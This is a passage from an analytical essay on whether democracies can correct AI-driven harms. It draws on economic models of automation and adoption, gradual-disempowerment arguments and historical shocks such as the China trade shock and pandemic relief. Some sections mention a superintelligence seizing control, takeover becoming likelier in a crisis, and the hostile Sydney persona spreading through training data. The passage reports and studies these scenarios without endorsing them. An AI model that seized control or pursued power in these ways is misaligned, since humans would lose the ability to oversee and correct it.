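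The *pacing problem* is the related difficulty that technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it. Amin and colleagues describe AI as growing exponentially while oversight follows a linear process. This is a loose comparison, because a parliament has no growth rate in the same units as a computer system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap as a subtraction:

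$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can do at time $t$, and $C_{\text{control}}$ for society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure. They also point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may be much stronger than they need to be. It's also possible that a gap is already dangerous even if it isn't growing.

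A law can also keep up without changing. A ban on fraud, for example, covers scams by letter, telephone and AI system. The pacing problem is worst where the existing law doesn't fit the new harm, or where enforcement depends on a fixed number of inspectors. The lag model is useful because it compares two quantities in months, but it works only for harms that someone can count.

### Waiting to learn

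In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a mathematical model of how long it is worth waiting to find out what a new technology does.

Acemoglu and Lensman's imaginary economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses, which a "disaster" would reveal at some unknown date. Their examples of disasters include ordinary harms such as mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy, and cyberattacks that disrupt production. After a disaster, each sector goes back to the old technology if it can, but some are stuck with the new one. They suggest that schools may be unable to get rid of ChatGPT even if it becomes clear that it harms learning. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

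In their model, a sector should switch to the new technology when:

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output the sector gets by switching now. $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. It multiplies the current yearly risk of a disaster, $\mu\lambda$, by the probability $\eta$ that the sector is stuck and by the loss if it is. That loss is the old output the sector gives up plus the amount by which the damage, $\delta$, exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate $\rho$ minus a growth rate $g$ turns a growing yearly amount into a present value.

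The correctability argument corresponds to the case where $\eta$ is zero. If every sector can go back after a disaster, the right side disappears, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one. The only reason for caution in this model is the chance that a sector can't go back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that every sector that can return to the old technology does so at once, so a slow parliament would add to the damage.

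They assume a 20% chance that the disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back. The damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output. They discount future output by 4% a year and assume the old technology improves by 2% a year. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

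A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, as it would if a better language model produced more convincing disinformation. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices little by comparison. By the economists' formula, the first sector should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and after about nine in the faster one. The faster technology starts earlier, but the sectors with the greatest potential for damage have to wait much longer.

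The long wait before anyone switches also depends on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old. With the same figures, if it started out more than 25% better, the least dangerous sectors should switch at once.

The surprising result also depends on the damage being large. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there, faster improvement calls for faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. Many ordinary harms probably belong in this group. Medical software that misses some cases of sepsis can do serious harm that is still smaller than the value of everything the new technology produces for hospitals. The damage from mass unemployment or the breakdown of fair elections might be larger than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when the size of the damage is unknown, even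 some chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer.

The model has other limits. Its mathematics works only if the new technology's growth rate stays below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it doesn't cover the much faster growth that some people expect from AI. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can discover the harm only through use, they learn nothing by waiting, and it would be better to try the technology in a few sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

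Left alone, firms would adopt the technology faster than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which therefore have little reason to hold back. A tax on use could correct this if its rate varied by sector. In a sector where the damage would be four times output and firms would bear half of it, the formula gives an initial tax of about 71% of output, assuming growth of 2.6%. A uniform tax can't change the order in which sectors switch, but a *regulatory sandbox* can, because it lets low-risk sectors choose freely and keeps the others out until a set date. The economists see a similar approach in the European Union's AI Act, which has special rules for high-risk uses. All of these policies require a government to know roughly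 where the damage would fall and to act before it occurs, which Collingridge thought was hard.

### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) model an economy where everyone knows what the technology does, so there is no hidden disaster, and automation raises productivity. They find that automation can still happen too fast.

Suppose, for example, that a claims handler on $60,000 a year loses her job to an AI system. She retrains for two years on an income of $20,000 and then finds work at $45,000. No bank will lend against a job she doesn't have yet, so she can't borrow to keep up her mortgage payments while she retrains. An extra $1,000 during those two years is therefore worth much more to her than $1,000 later. Her old employer compares costs and profits over time at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly she needs money in those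 years, so it automates her job sooner than it would if it had to consider that need.

In the model, displaced workers wait for a chance to change occupation. Some go through unemployment or retraining, and all lose some productivity permanently because their old skills don't fully transfer. If they find new work slowly and can borrow little, firms automate too much. A tax on automation then raises displaced workers' incomes when they need the money most. Beraja and Zorzi show that such a tax would be worthwhile even for a government that didn't care about inequality. The tax should slow automation while workers are changing occupations and disappear in the long run.

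They then fitted a more detailed version to American data, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. In this version, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without intervention. The best policy stretches this to 22 years with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of spending 0.80% more, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

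That is a modest gain. Its size depends heavily on the details, so it is less certain than the direction of the result. An earlier working paper by Beraja and Zorzi put the welfare gain at 4%.

Beraja and Zorzi also assume that the government can't simply give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition. If it could, it wouldn't need to slow automation for this reason. They estimate that matching the benefit of the tax would take a payment of about $20,000 to the average displaced worker. The total would be orders of magnitude higher than the budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. A country made rich by AI could afford this later, but the surplus objection applies in the early years, when the claims handler needs the money.

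The opening case, in which half of all office jobs disappear within three years, would be much harsher than anything in this model. The model's workers can move to another occupation, and their incomes partly recover. If AI could do the new jobs as well, the claims handler would have no higher future salary to borrow against, and slowing automation by a few years might only postpone her loss. Beraja and Zorzi also assume that the government responds without delay. They show that taxing automation from the start could help, but not that a real legislature would do it in time.

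### When AI progress speeds itself up

In the lag model, the doubling time stays the same, but it could shrink if AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. After 24 months, the harm has grown more than 400-fold instead of 64-fold. The formula gives infinite harm after 40 months, which is impossible in practice.

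Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has reached this stage. They look for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI's capabilities would keep improving at an increasing rate even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They multiply three numbers: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much those improvements raise AI's capabilities, and how much the added capabilities increase research effort. If the product is greater than one, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

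They estimate the first number at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, using a general score of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. The third must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the score would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a reported fourfold gain in the productivity of Anthropic's engineers while the company's models improved by 16 points. The economists think the fourfold gain is very likely too high.

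On these figures, AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself. But Cunningham and colleagues are unsure about both the data and the model, and they think the return from each extra point is increasing. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Shortages of computing power, a lack of good data or political opposition could prevent one.

Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that the costs of a transition rise with its speed, as some economists argue happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing. Beraja and Zorzi's model suggests one reason, which is that more workers would be looking for new jobs at the same time with little to live on. Cunningham and colleagues also think regulators, democratic procedures and legal systems might fall behind if change accelerates. These are informed judgements and not results from their equations, which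 describe research, computing power and output but not how long lawmakers take to respond.

Their discussion of slow institutions also covers the danger that rapid technological change might give political elites a temporary surge in real power, which they could use to take control of institutions. A faster legislature would be little protection if the elites had captured it too.

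## Arguments that AI weakens the institutions meant to correct it

A legislature can lose its power to correct harms even if nobody takes control of it. Suppose the country in the opening case still has its parliament, courts and elections ten years after half its office jobs disappeared. AI systems draft its bills and forecast its budget, and three AI companies pay most of its taxes. Voters elect a party that promises to double the basic income. The finance ministry's AI system forecasts that the necessary tax rise would drive the companies abroad. Nobody at the ministry can check the forecast any more, so the party drops the plan. Humans still hold every office, and parliament could legally have passed the law.

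People in that country have formal control but little effective control. The erosion objection is that AI could gradually bring a real country to this point, so continued elections don't establish premise 4 of the correctability argument. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Each time officials leave a decision to AI, they lose some of their ability to judge the next one, until they lack the expertise to dispute any of them. The finance ministry could have lost its forecasters through a series of sensible choices to use the more accurate system.

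### Why institutions serve people at all

The best-known version of the objection is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system ever plots to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why governments, markets and cultures do roughly what people want today. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which the researchers consider more important, is that these institutions can't function without people. A government that lets its population become sick and uneducated will run short of tax revenue and capable soldiers, whoever wins the next election. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI replaces people as workers, officials and soldiers,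 it removes the second influence and also weakens the first, since a strike achieves nothing when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. Most of a café's customers can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work, the money will go elsewhere, and businesses will cater to whoever has it.

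Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace staff with AI. An insurer whose staff check every decision would lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, while AI systems carry few equivalent obligations. Expectations could speed up the process. If students think AI will soon handle insurance claims, they won't train for the job, and in five years an insurer that wants to hire a person could find nobody qualified.

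The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, though entertainment may be almost free. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, voters might see their pay rise for years and conclude that nothing needed correcting.

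**Culture.** Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit on harmful beliefs will weaken once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read. People slowly learned to recognise spam, but AI could produce new kinds of propaganda faster than people learn to recognise them.

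Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make unrelated models behave similarly. This is weak evidence for the larger claim, since Sydney did little harm and spread because people found it interesting. The cultural argument is relevant to whether AI harms can be corrected mainly because voters have to agree that a problem exists before they can demand a remedy.

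**The state.** Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to be more responsive. They also say that investment in schooling and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies two generations later.

A made-up budget shows how the incentive could fade. Suppose $80 of every $100 in tax revenue comes from workers and what they spend. If the government neglects schools and hospitals until workers earn a tenth less, it loses about $8. If AI companies come to pay $90 of every $100, and workers only $10, the same neglect costs the government $1. It would then have much less financial reason to maintain these services, though ministers may still care about schools and voters may still punish them for neglect.

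Soldiers and police officers also limit governments, because they can refuse orders. They have a reason to refuse when a ruler mistreats the population, which includes their families. A government that used autonomous weapons instead would not face this limit, and AI surveillance could help it stop a protest before it grew. If AI systems write and interpret most legislation, the law may also become so complicated that citizens, and even the politicians who vote for it, can't follow it without asking another AI system.

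### When one institution tries to rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions check one another also work in the opposite direction. A state can tax companies, and a hostile public can make politicians do it, but companies can also use their money to influence government policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. An AI company whose profits depended on replacing workers would have similar reasons to lobby, and more money to lobby with as more workers were replaced.

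Some remedies for AI's economic harms could also weaken the voters who demand them. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, it could reduce poverty and repair some of the economic damage. But people who used to provide most of the state's revenue would then depend on the state for most of their own income, so they would lose influence over the government as it gained influence over them.

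*Gradual Disempowerment* claims to show a substantial risk, not an inevitable outcome. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers don't know where the points of no return are, or how to tell helpful use of AI from a harmful loss of influence. They propose measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how hard new laws are for humans to understand. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they think people can still intervene.

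Studies of current AI use can't yet show whether AI weakens the institutions meant to correct it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, distinguishes the disempowerment of individual users from the permanent, structural disempowerment described in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People who let chatbots make their decisions may be worse off, but even widespread harm of this kind wouldn't show that governments have stopped needing their citizens. The study also suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If so, some workers would keep their bargaining power for a while after others lost theirs.

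### Living on an income that parliament can repeal

The *leverage argument* is the part of the erosion objection that bears most directly on job loss. A claims handler who lives on her wages can protect her income by voting or by going on strike with her colleagues. Once the insurer no longer needs her, she has only the vote, and parliament can withdraw any basic income it grants her.

The possibility of repeal isn't enough to make this dangerous. Legislatures can already repeal pensions and unemployment insurance. What matters is whether people can win the income back. Suppose there is a chance $r$ each year that parliament abolishes the basic income, and a chance $s$ each year that voters get it restored once it has gone. In the long run, the share of years without it is:

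$$\frac{r}{r+s}$$

As an illustration with invented figures, if the income has a 2% chance of repeal each year and, once repealed, a 25% chance of restoration each year, people go without it in about 7% of years over the long run. If their influence shrinks until the yearly chance of restoration is 1%, they go without it in about 67% of years, even though repeal is no more likely. The correctability argument assumes something like the first case, but according to the erosion objection, mass automation could turn it into the second.

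Defenders of the leverage argument often compare this future to *rentier states*, countries funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the revenue to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, draws the same comparison and argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

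Oil states are a helpful but limited comparison. Some Gulf monarchies have given their citizens generous subsidies and public jobs but little say in government, so losing political influence needn't mean poverty. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from wages. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to staff its hospitals, army and ministries. No oil state has been able to do without its people in all these roles, so none is a full test of the argument.

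A later parliament can also repeal a tax that was passed early. An early law would help most if it also gave people something harder to take away than a yearly payment, such as shares in AI companies. Even ownership may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth.

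### Whether some humans would stay in charge

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* in online discussions accept that most people might lose their jobs, but doubt that humanity as a whole would lose power. They argue that if AI systems do what their owners want, shareholders and rulers will selfishly use them to protect their own positions, without needing to coordinate.

A defender of the paper responds by imagining two competing groups. One asks its AI systems to make the group as powerful as possible. The other asks the same, provided that its human members stay in charge. The defender argues that the first group should win because it has fewer constraints, and that its humans end up without power. The critics reply that the condition is only a slight disadvantage. AI systems could run the second group just as ruthlessly from day to day and leave the humans only the final say over how to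 use the proceeds. Keeping people alive would also be inexpensive, since by one critic's estimate feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output.

Keeping people comfortable costs more than feeding them, but it would take a smaller share of output as AI increased production. If supporting everyone at today's standard took half of today's output, it would take only 2.5% once output was twenty times larger. The temptation to cut off that support would therefore be strongest in the early years, when a country that spent half its output on its people could fall behind a rival that spent the money on data centres and weapons.

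The critics have a good point about owners, but it gives everyone else little comfort. If a few hundred people kept control of the AI systems and everyone else lived on what those few chose to give, that would be the oligarchy Scott Alexander fears. The critics also assume that developers solve alignment, and if developers don't, the owners' orders may not protect even the owners.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how such a concentration of power might begin. The benefits of AI go mainly to a few companies and countries, autonomous armies and surveillance help rulers control everyone else, and disinformation makes it harder for the rest of society to organise against them. Those with the best access to AI then use it to gain more power. Each of these developments is an ordinary harm as long as existing governments can still reverse it.

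### Harms that combine

Humans could lose control suddenly. A society that could cope with job losses, cyberattacks and disinformation separately might still collapse if they arrived together.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The *decisive* route is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a superintelligence seizing control to pursue a badly specified goal. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares the second route to climate change, where each emission does little harm but together they can do irreversible damage.

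Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A basic income officially exists but falls short because companies have resisted the taxes to pay for it. Deepfakes have left people unable to agree on basic facts, and hackers can get into everything from refrigerators to power stations. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't calm people who no longer believe them, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

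Kasirzadeh calls the 2040 story a thought experiment, and it shows only that the accumulative route is coherent. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of covid-19 and its economic effects showed. The story is still much more convincing about the collapse than about its permanence, because these connections make a global crisis more likely but don't show that people could never rebuild.

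Bales makes a similar case more carefully, using the idea of a *polycrisis*, a set of crises that interact to do more damage than they would separately. His argument has three claims: AI will cause several different harms, these harms will make one another much worse, and together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He assumes a fairly familiar world in which no single actor dominates and humans can keep up with the pace of change. He also assumes that no AI system has limitless ambitions.

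The second claim is the most important for lawmakers, because Bales suggests that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality create a large group of frustrated people who want to replace the existing elite, and the conflict weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money and attention. At the worst points of the covid-19 pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity left for anything else.
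- Wealthy people with private hospitals and gated communities notice less of the damage, and have less reason to fix it.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong.

In the lag model, the fast-growing scams cost residents $3.6 billion in the two years before a law stopped them. If a wave of cyberattacks kept the responsible officials busy and delayed that law by four months, the total would rise to $7.3 billion, even if neither the scammers nor the hackers became more capable. The extra $3.7 billion wouldn't appear in a separate estimate of either harm.

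Bales notes that interactions can also help, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He leaves out such cases and most of AI's benefits to examine how things could go badly wrong, a method he compares to NASA's study of possible failures before a space mission. He claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more research. He says he hasn't shown that it is more likely than not, so a reader can accept his argument and still think the probability is low.

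### Objections and replies

**Retired people have power without working.** In most rich democracies, pensioners produce little for the market, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions, evidently largely because pensioners vote. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the leverage argument, in which people who don't work lose their influence.

But retired people live in a society that still needs most of its adults to work. Those workers hope to retire themselves, and many have parents who depend on a pension, so they have reasons to defend the system. Many pensioners also own homes and savings, and they can say they paid in for decades. If nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, there would be no large group of workers to support their claim. The example shows that a group without economic leverage can keep its political power while elections work well, but not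 whether elections would keep working if almost nobody had that leverage.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that governments could concentrate redistribution on people who lose their jobs. Taxes might also distort the behaviour of AI systems less than that of human workers, who may work less when a tax makes work less rewarding.

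This is a reasonable answer to the claim that automation by itself abolishes democracy, because a government that wanted to cancel elections would still have to persuade or defeat many people. It is weaker against the finance ministry example, where people vote freely but their representatives can't tell whether the promised policy would work.

**AI could strengthen oversight.** A member of parliament can't read a 3,000-page bill overnight, but an AI adviser could read it and point out any clause that benefits a donor. It could also check the finance ministry's forecast, which nobody in the opening example could do. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing better forecasting tools and AI delegates to represent people's interests. If such advisers were reliable and every citizen had one, people might understand their government better than they do now.

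How much this helps would depend on who controlled the advisers. If the same company built the forecasting systems for both the ministry and parliament, parliament's system might repeat the ministry system's mistakes or favour the same company. An adviser can also tell a citizen that a law will hurt her without giving her any means to stop it. Better information would mostly help people recognise a harm and choose a remedy, and would do less to replace the bargaining power they lost when employers stopped needing them.

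**Competition may force people to delegate anyway.** Even with excellent advisers, humans need time to think. A company that waits a week for its board to discuss each decision may lose to a rival whose AI systems decide at once. Countries face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if one country limits AI to protect its citizens' influence, economic power may move to countries whose people have the least influence.

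However, delegating decisions is different from losing control of them. Shareholders leave thousands of decisions to managers and can still replace them. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. People keep control if they could take the decisions back on terms they would accept. A board that can switch to another AI supplier within a month probably could, but a government with no trained tax officials left probably couldn't for at least several years.

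**People would resist.** The most direct published criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which examines both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's scenario. Jedlička objects that in both accounts feedback only makes the danger worse, and people mostly watch as their institutions decay. Disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance, from the English Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the film and television writers whose 2023 strike demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

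He also criticises the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of job protection and social security, which may help it absorb mass layoffs. China's ruling party tightly controls how companies use the technology. Humans might therefore lose influence in one country but not in another, and people could learn from the difference.

If Jedlička is right, a smooth, worldwide decline is less likely, but the future still isn't safe. He expects that people who depend on AI companies for their living could form one political bloc and those who have lost out another, with serious conflict between them. That conflict might produce better laws or damage the institutions that write them. He also admits that machine-breaking had little lasting effect. The writers could strike because studios still needed them. If resistance depends on leverage,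 it will work best early, before most people have felt the harm.

### The line between ordinary and catastrophic harm

If the erosion objection is right, a country could lose control through a series of ordinary harms. For example, an insurer might replace its staff with AI, then the tax office its inspectors, and then the army its recruits. Humans would still be in charge after each change, so anyone who judged the changes one at a time would count them all as ordinary.

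Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers shouldn't treat social and existential risks as separate subjects, but she doesn't claim that every social harm threatens civilisation. A biased hiring tool is unjust, but a court can still order the employer to stop using it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that depending on AI doesn't have to end in a permanent loss of human influence.

The size of a harm is a poor guide to whether it weakens human control. Fraud that costs billions may leave courts and elections intact, while a cheap system that replaces a country's few hundred experienced election officials could do far more lasting damage. Bales suggests paying particular attention to harms that concentrate power or reduce society's ability to respond to problems. Some kinds of job loss would then rank near the top and others well below.

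It would also change the comparison with a takeover. Bales argues that a takeover is more likely to succeed in a society already in crisis, because AI systems may hold more power from the start and people are less able to recognise the danger and agree on what to do. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of takeover meant an expected loss of 100 welfare-years over 10,000 years. If the ordinary harm raised that chance to 1.1%, it would add 10 welfare-years to the expected loss, 20 times its direct damage. Someone who cares only about the long-term future would then have a strong reason to prevent the ordinary harm.

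A painful crisis over jobs might instead make voters more cautious about AI and lower the chance of a takeover to 0.9%. Bales doubts that this would make society safer overall, since the crisis would also damage society's ability to act on the warning.

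## How governments met earlier economic shocks and automated errors

According to premise 4 of the correctability argument, humans who are still in control will notice a harm, want to correct it and be able to. In each of the following cases, elected politicians kept their legal powers, but some acted within two weeks and others took two decades.

### Pandemic relief in the United States

President Donald Trump declared a national emergency over covid-19 on 13 March 2020. The next week, about 3.3 million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits, up from fewer than 300,000 the week before. On 27 March, he signed the CARES Act, a relief package worth about $2 trillion. It sent most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and opened those benefits to self-employed people, who did not normally qualify.

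The first large batch of $1,200 payments reached bank accounts in mid-April, less than three weeks after the signing. The federal tax authority already had the bank details of people who had recently received tax refunds, so it could pay them without an application. By early June it had sent 159 million payments. People who earned too little to have to file a tax return often waited longer, although they tended to need the money most.

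Unemployment benefits were slower because each state runs its own system, often on decades-old software. The new claims overwhelmed many of these systems, and some people went months without a payment. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because states couldn't quickly reprogram their computers to replace a set share of each person's wages. As a result, most eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes at between $100 billion and $135 billion.

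Unemployment insurance is an *automatic stabiliser*, a programme that pays out more in a downturn without a new law. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends it over new schemes aimed at AI, while conceding that the system struggled during the pandemic and still leaves some people out. Its offices and computers still have to handle the extra claims in a downturn.

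Congress gave most of the pandemic aid an expiry date. The extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits ended in late July 2020, when about one in ten workers was still unemployed. Apart from a few weeks of stopgap money, nothing replaced it until Congress agreed on $300 a week in late December. The last federal supplements ended in September 2021, and about half of the states had already withdrawn by then. Monthly payments to parents began in July 2021 and stopped after December because Congress didn't renew them. On the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, though the end of other pandemic payments also contributed.

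These programmes expired on their own, so their opponents didn't need to repeal them. A basic income passed in a hurry after mass job losses could end the same way, unless the law kept it in force until a later parliament voted to end it. A claims handler whose job had gone for good would still need the money long after the emergency was over.

### The China trade shock

Chinese imports did lasting damage to some American towns without causing a national emergency. The imports grew during the 1990s, and much faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Furniture, clothing and toy factories closed one at a time, while shoppers across the country paid lower prices.

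The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured the damage in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the mainland United States into 722 *commuting zones*, areas in which most people both live and work, and calculated how exposed each zone was to the growth in Chinese imports:

$$\text{Exposure}_i = \sum_j \frac{L_{ij}}{L_j}\cdot\frac{\Delta M_j}{L_i}$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is the number of people in zone $i$ who work in industry $j$, $L_j$ is the number in that industry nationwide, and $L_i$ is the number of workers in the zone. $\Delta M_j$ is the growth in American imports of that industry's goods from China. Suppose a zone has 50,000 workers, including a tenth of the country's furniture makers, and furniture imports grow by $1 billion. The zone's share of that growth is $100 million, or $2,000 per worker.

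Imports also rise when Americans buy more of everything, which helps local factories, so a simple comparison of zones could be misleading. The economists therefore looked at Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. If Chinese furniture sales were also growing in Germany and Japan, the likely cause was China's increasing capacity rather than American demand. They used only the growth in American imports that sales to these other countries predicted.

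They found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. In the invented furniture zone, the drop would be 1.2 points. By their estimate, Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. For each $1,000 of exposure, household earnings fell by about $550 a year per adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 per person. The method compares harder-hit places with others, so it can't show whether the country as a whole gained or lost from the trade.

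Import growth levelled off around 2010. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), the same economists found that employment rates and incomes in the hardest-hit zones were still lower in 2019 than they would have been otherwise. Their later paper with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, *Places versus People* (2025), used records that follow individual workers. The total number of jobs in the exposed zones recovered after 2010, but most of the recovery came from young people and immigrants who took their first American jobs in services such as health care and retail. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs, and as a group they never fully recovered their lost earnings.

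This is the translator's problem on a national scale. The United States already had a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962 and offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits. According to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 displaced workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. That is a substantial sum per person, but the programme reached few people and never cost as much as $1 billion in a year, whereas the first round of pandemic cheques cost more than $250 billion.

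This was partly because workers had to prove why they had lost their jobs. They or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether imports were responsible. The Department approved about 61% of petitions over the programme's life. Hyman and colleagues note that investigators often had trouble separating the effects of trade from those of automation at the same factory. A fund for victims of AI would have the same difficulty if an insurer cut its staff during a recession, moved some of the work abroad and bought an AI system in the same year.

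Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. By then the evidence of the damage was far better than in 2001, when many economists expected displaced workers to adjust more easily than they did. The lapse is hard to reconcile with the idea that lawmakers will act once they understand a problem.

### Tools that worked

Workers aged 50 or over in the trade programme could choose *wage insurance* instead of retraining. If someone who had earned $50,000 took a new job at $40,000, the programme paid half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for up to two years. This gave people a reason to accept a lower-paid job instead of holding out for one like their old job.

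Hyman and colleagues evaluated wage insurance using Census Bureau data on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They compared workers who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who lost them just after. The two groups are much alike, except that only the older one qualifies for wage insurance. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so some people stop working. The economists therefore repeated the comparison among workers whose petitions the Department of Labor had rejected, who faced the same change in disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. To use made-up numbers, if employment was 5 percentage points higher just above the age limit among approved workers and 3 points lower among rejected ones, the estimated effect of wage insurance would be 8 points.

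Eligibility for wage insurance raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), which recommends similar programmes for workers displaced by AI, gives the increase as "8% to 17%". This makes it sound smaller than it was. If half of the workers would have had jobs anyway, a rise of 8 to 17 percentage points brings that share to between 58% and 67%, while a rise of 8% to 17% brings it only to between 54% and 58.5%.

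Over four years, eligible workers also earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630. The gain came mostly from finding work sooner, and their new jobs were no better or worse than other people's. Higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits more than paid for the programme.

The government took seven years to get the design right. Congress introduced a pilot version in 2002 that required people to find a new job within 26 weeks, and few took part. The permanent version dropped this deadline in 2009. Over 40% of eligible workers who later found jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the old rule would have excluded them.

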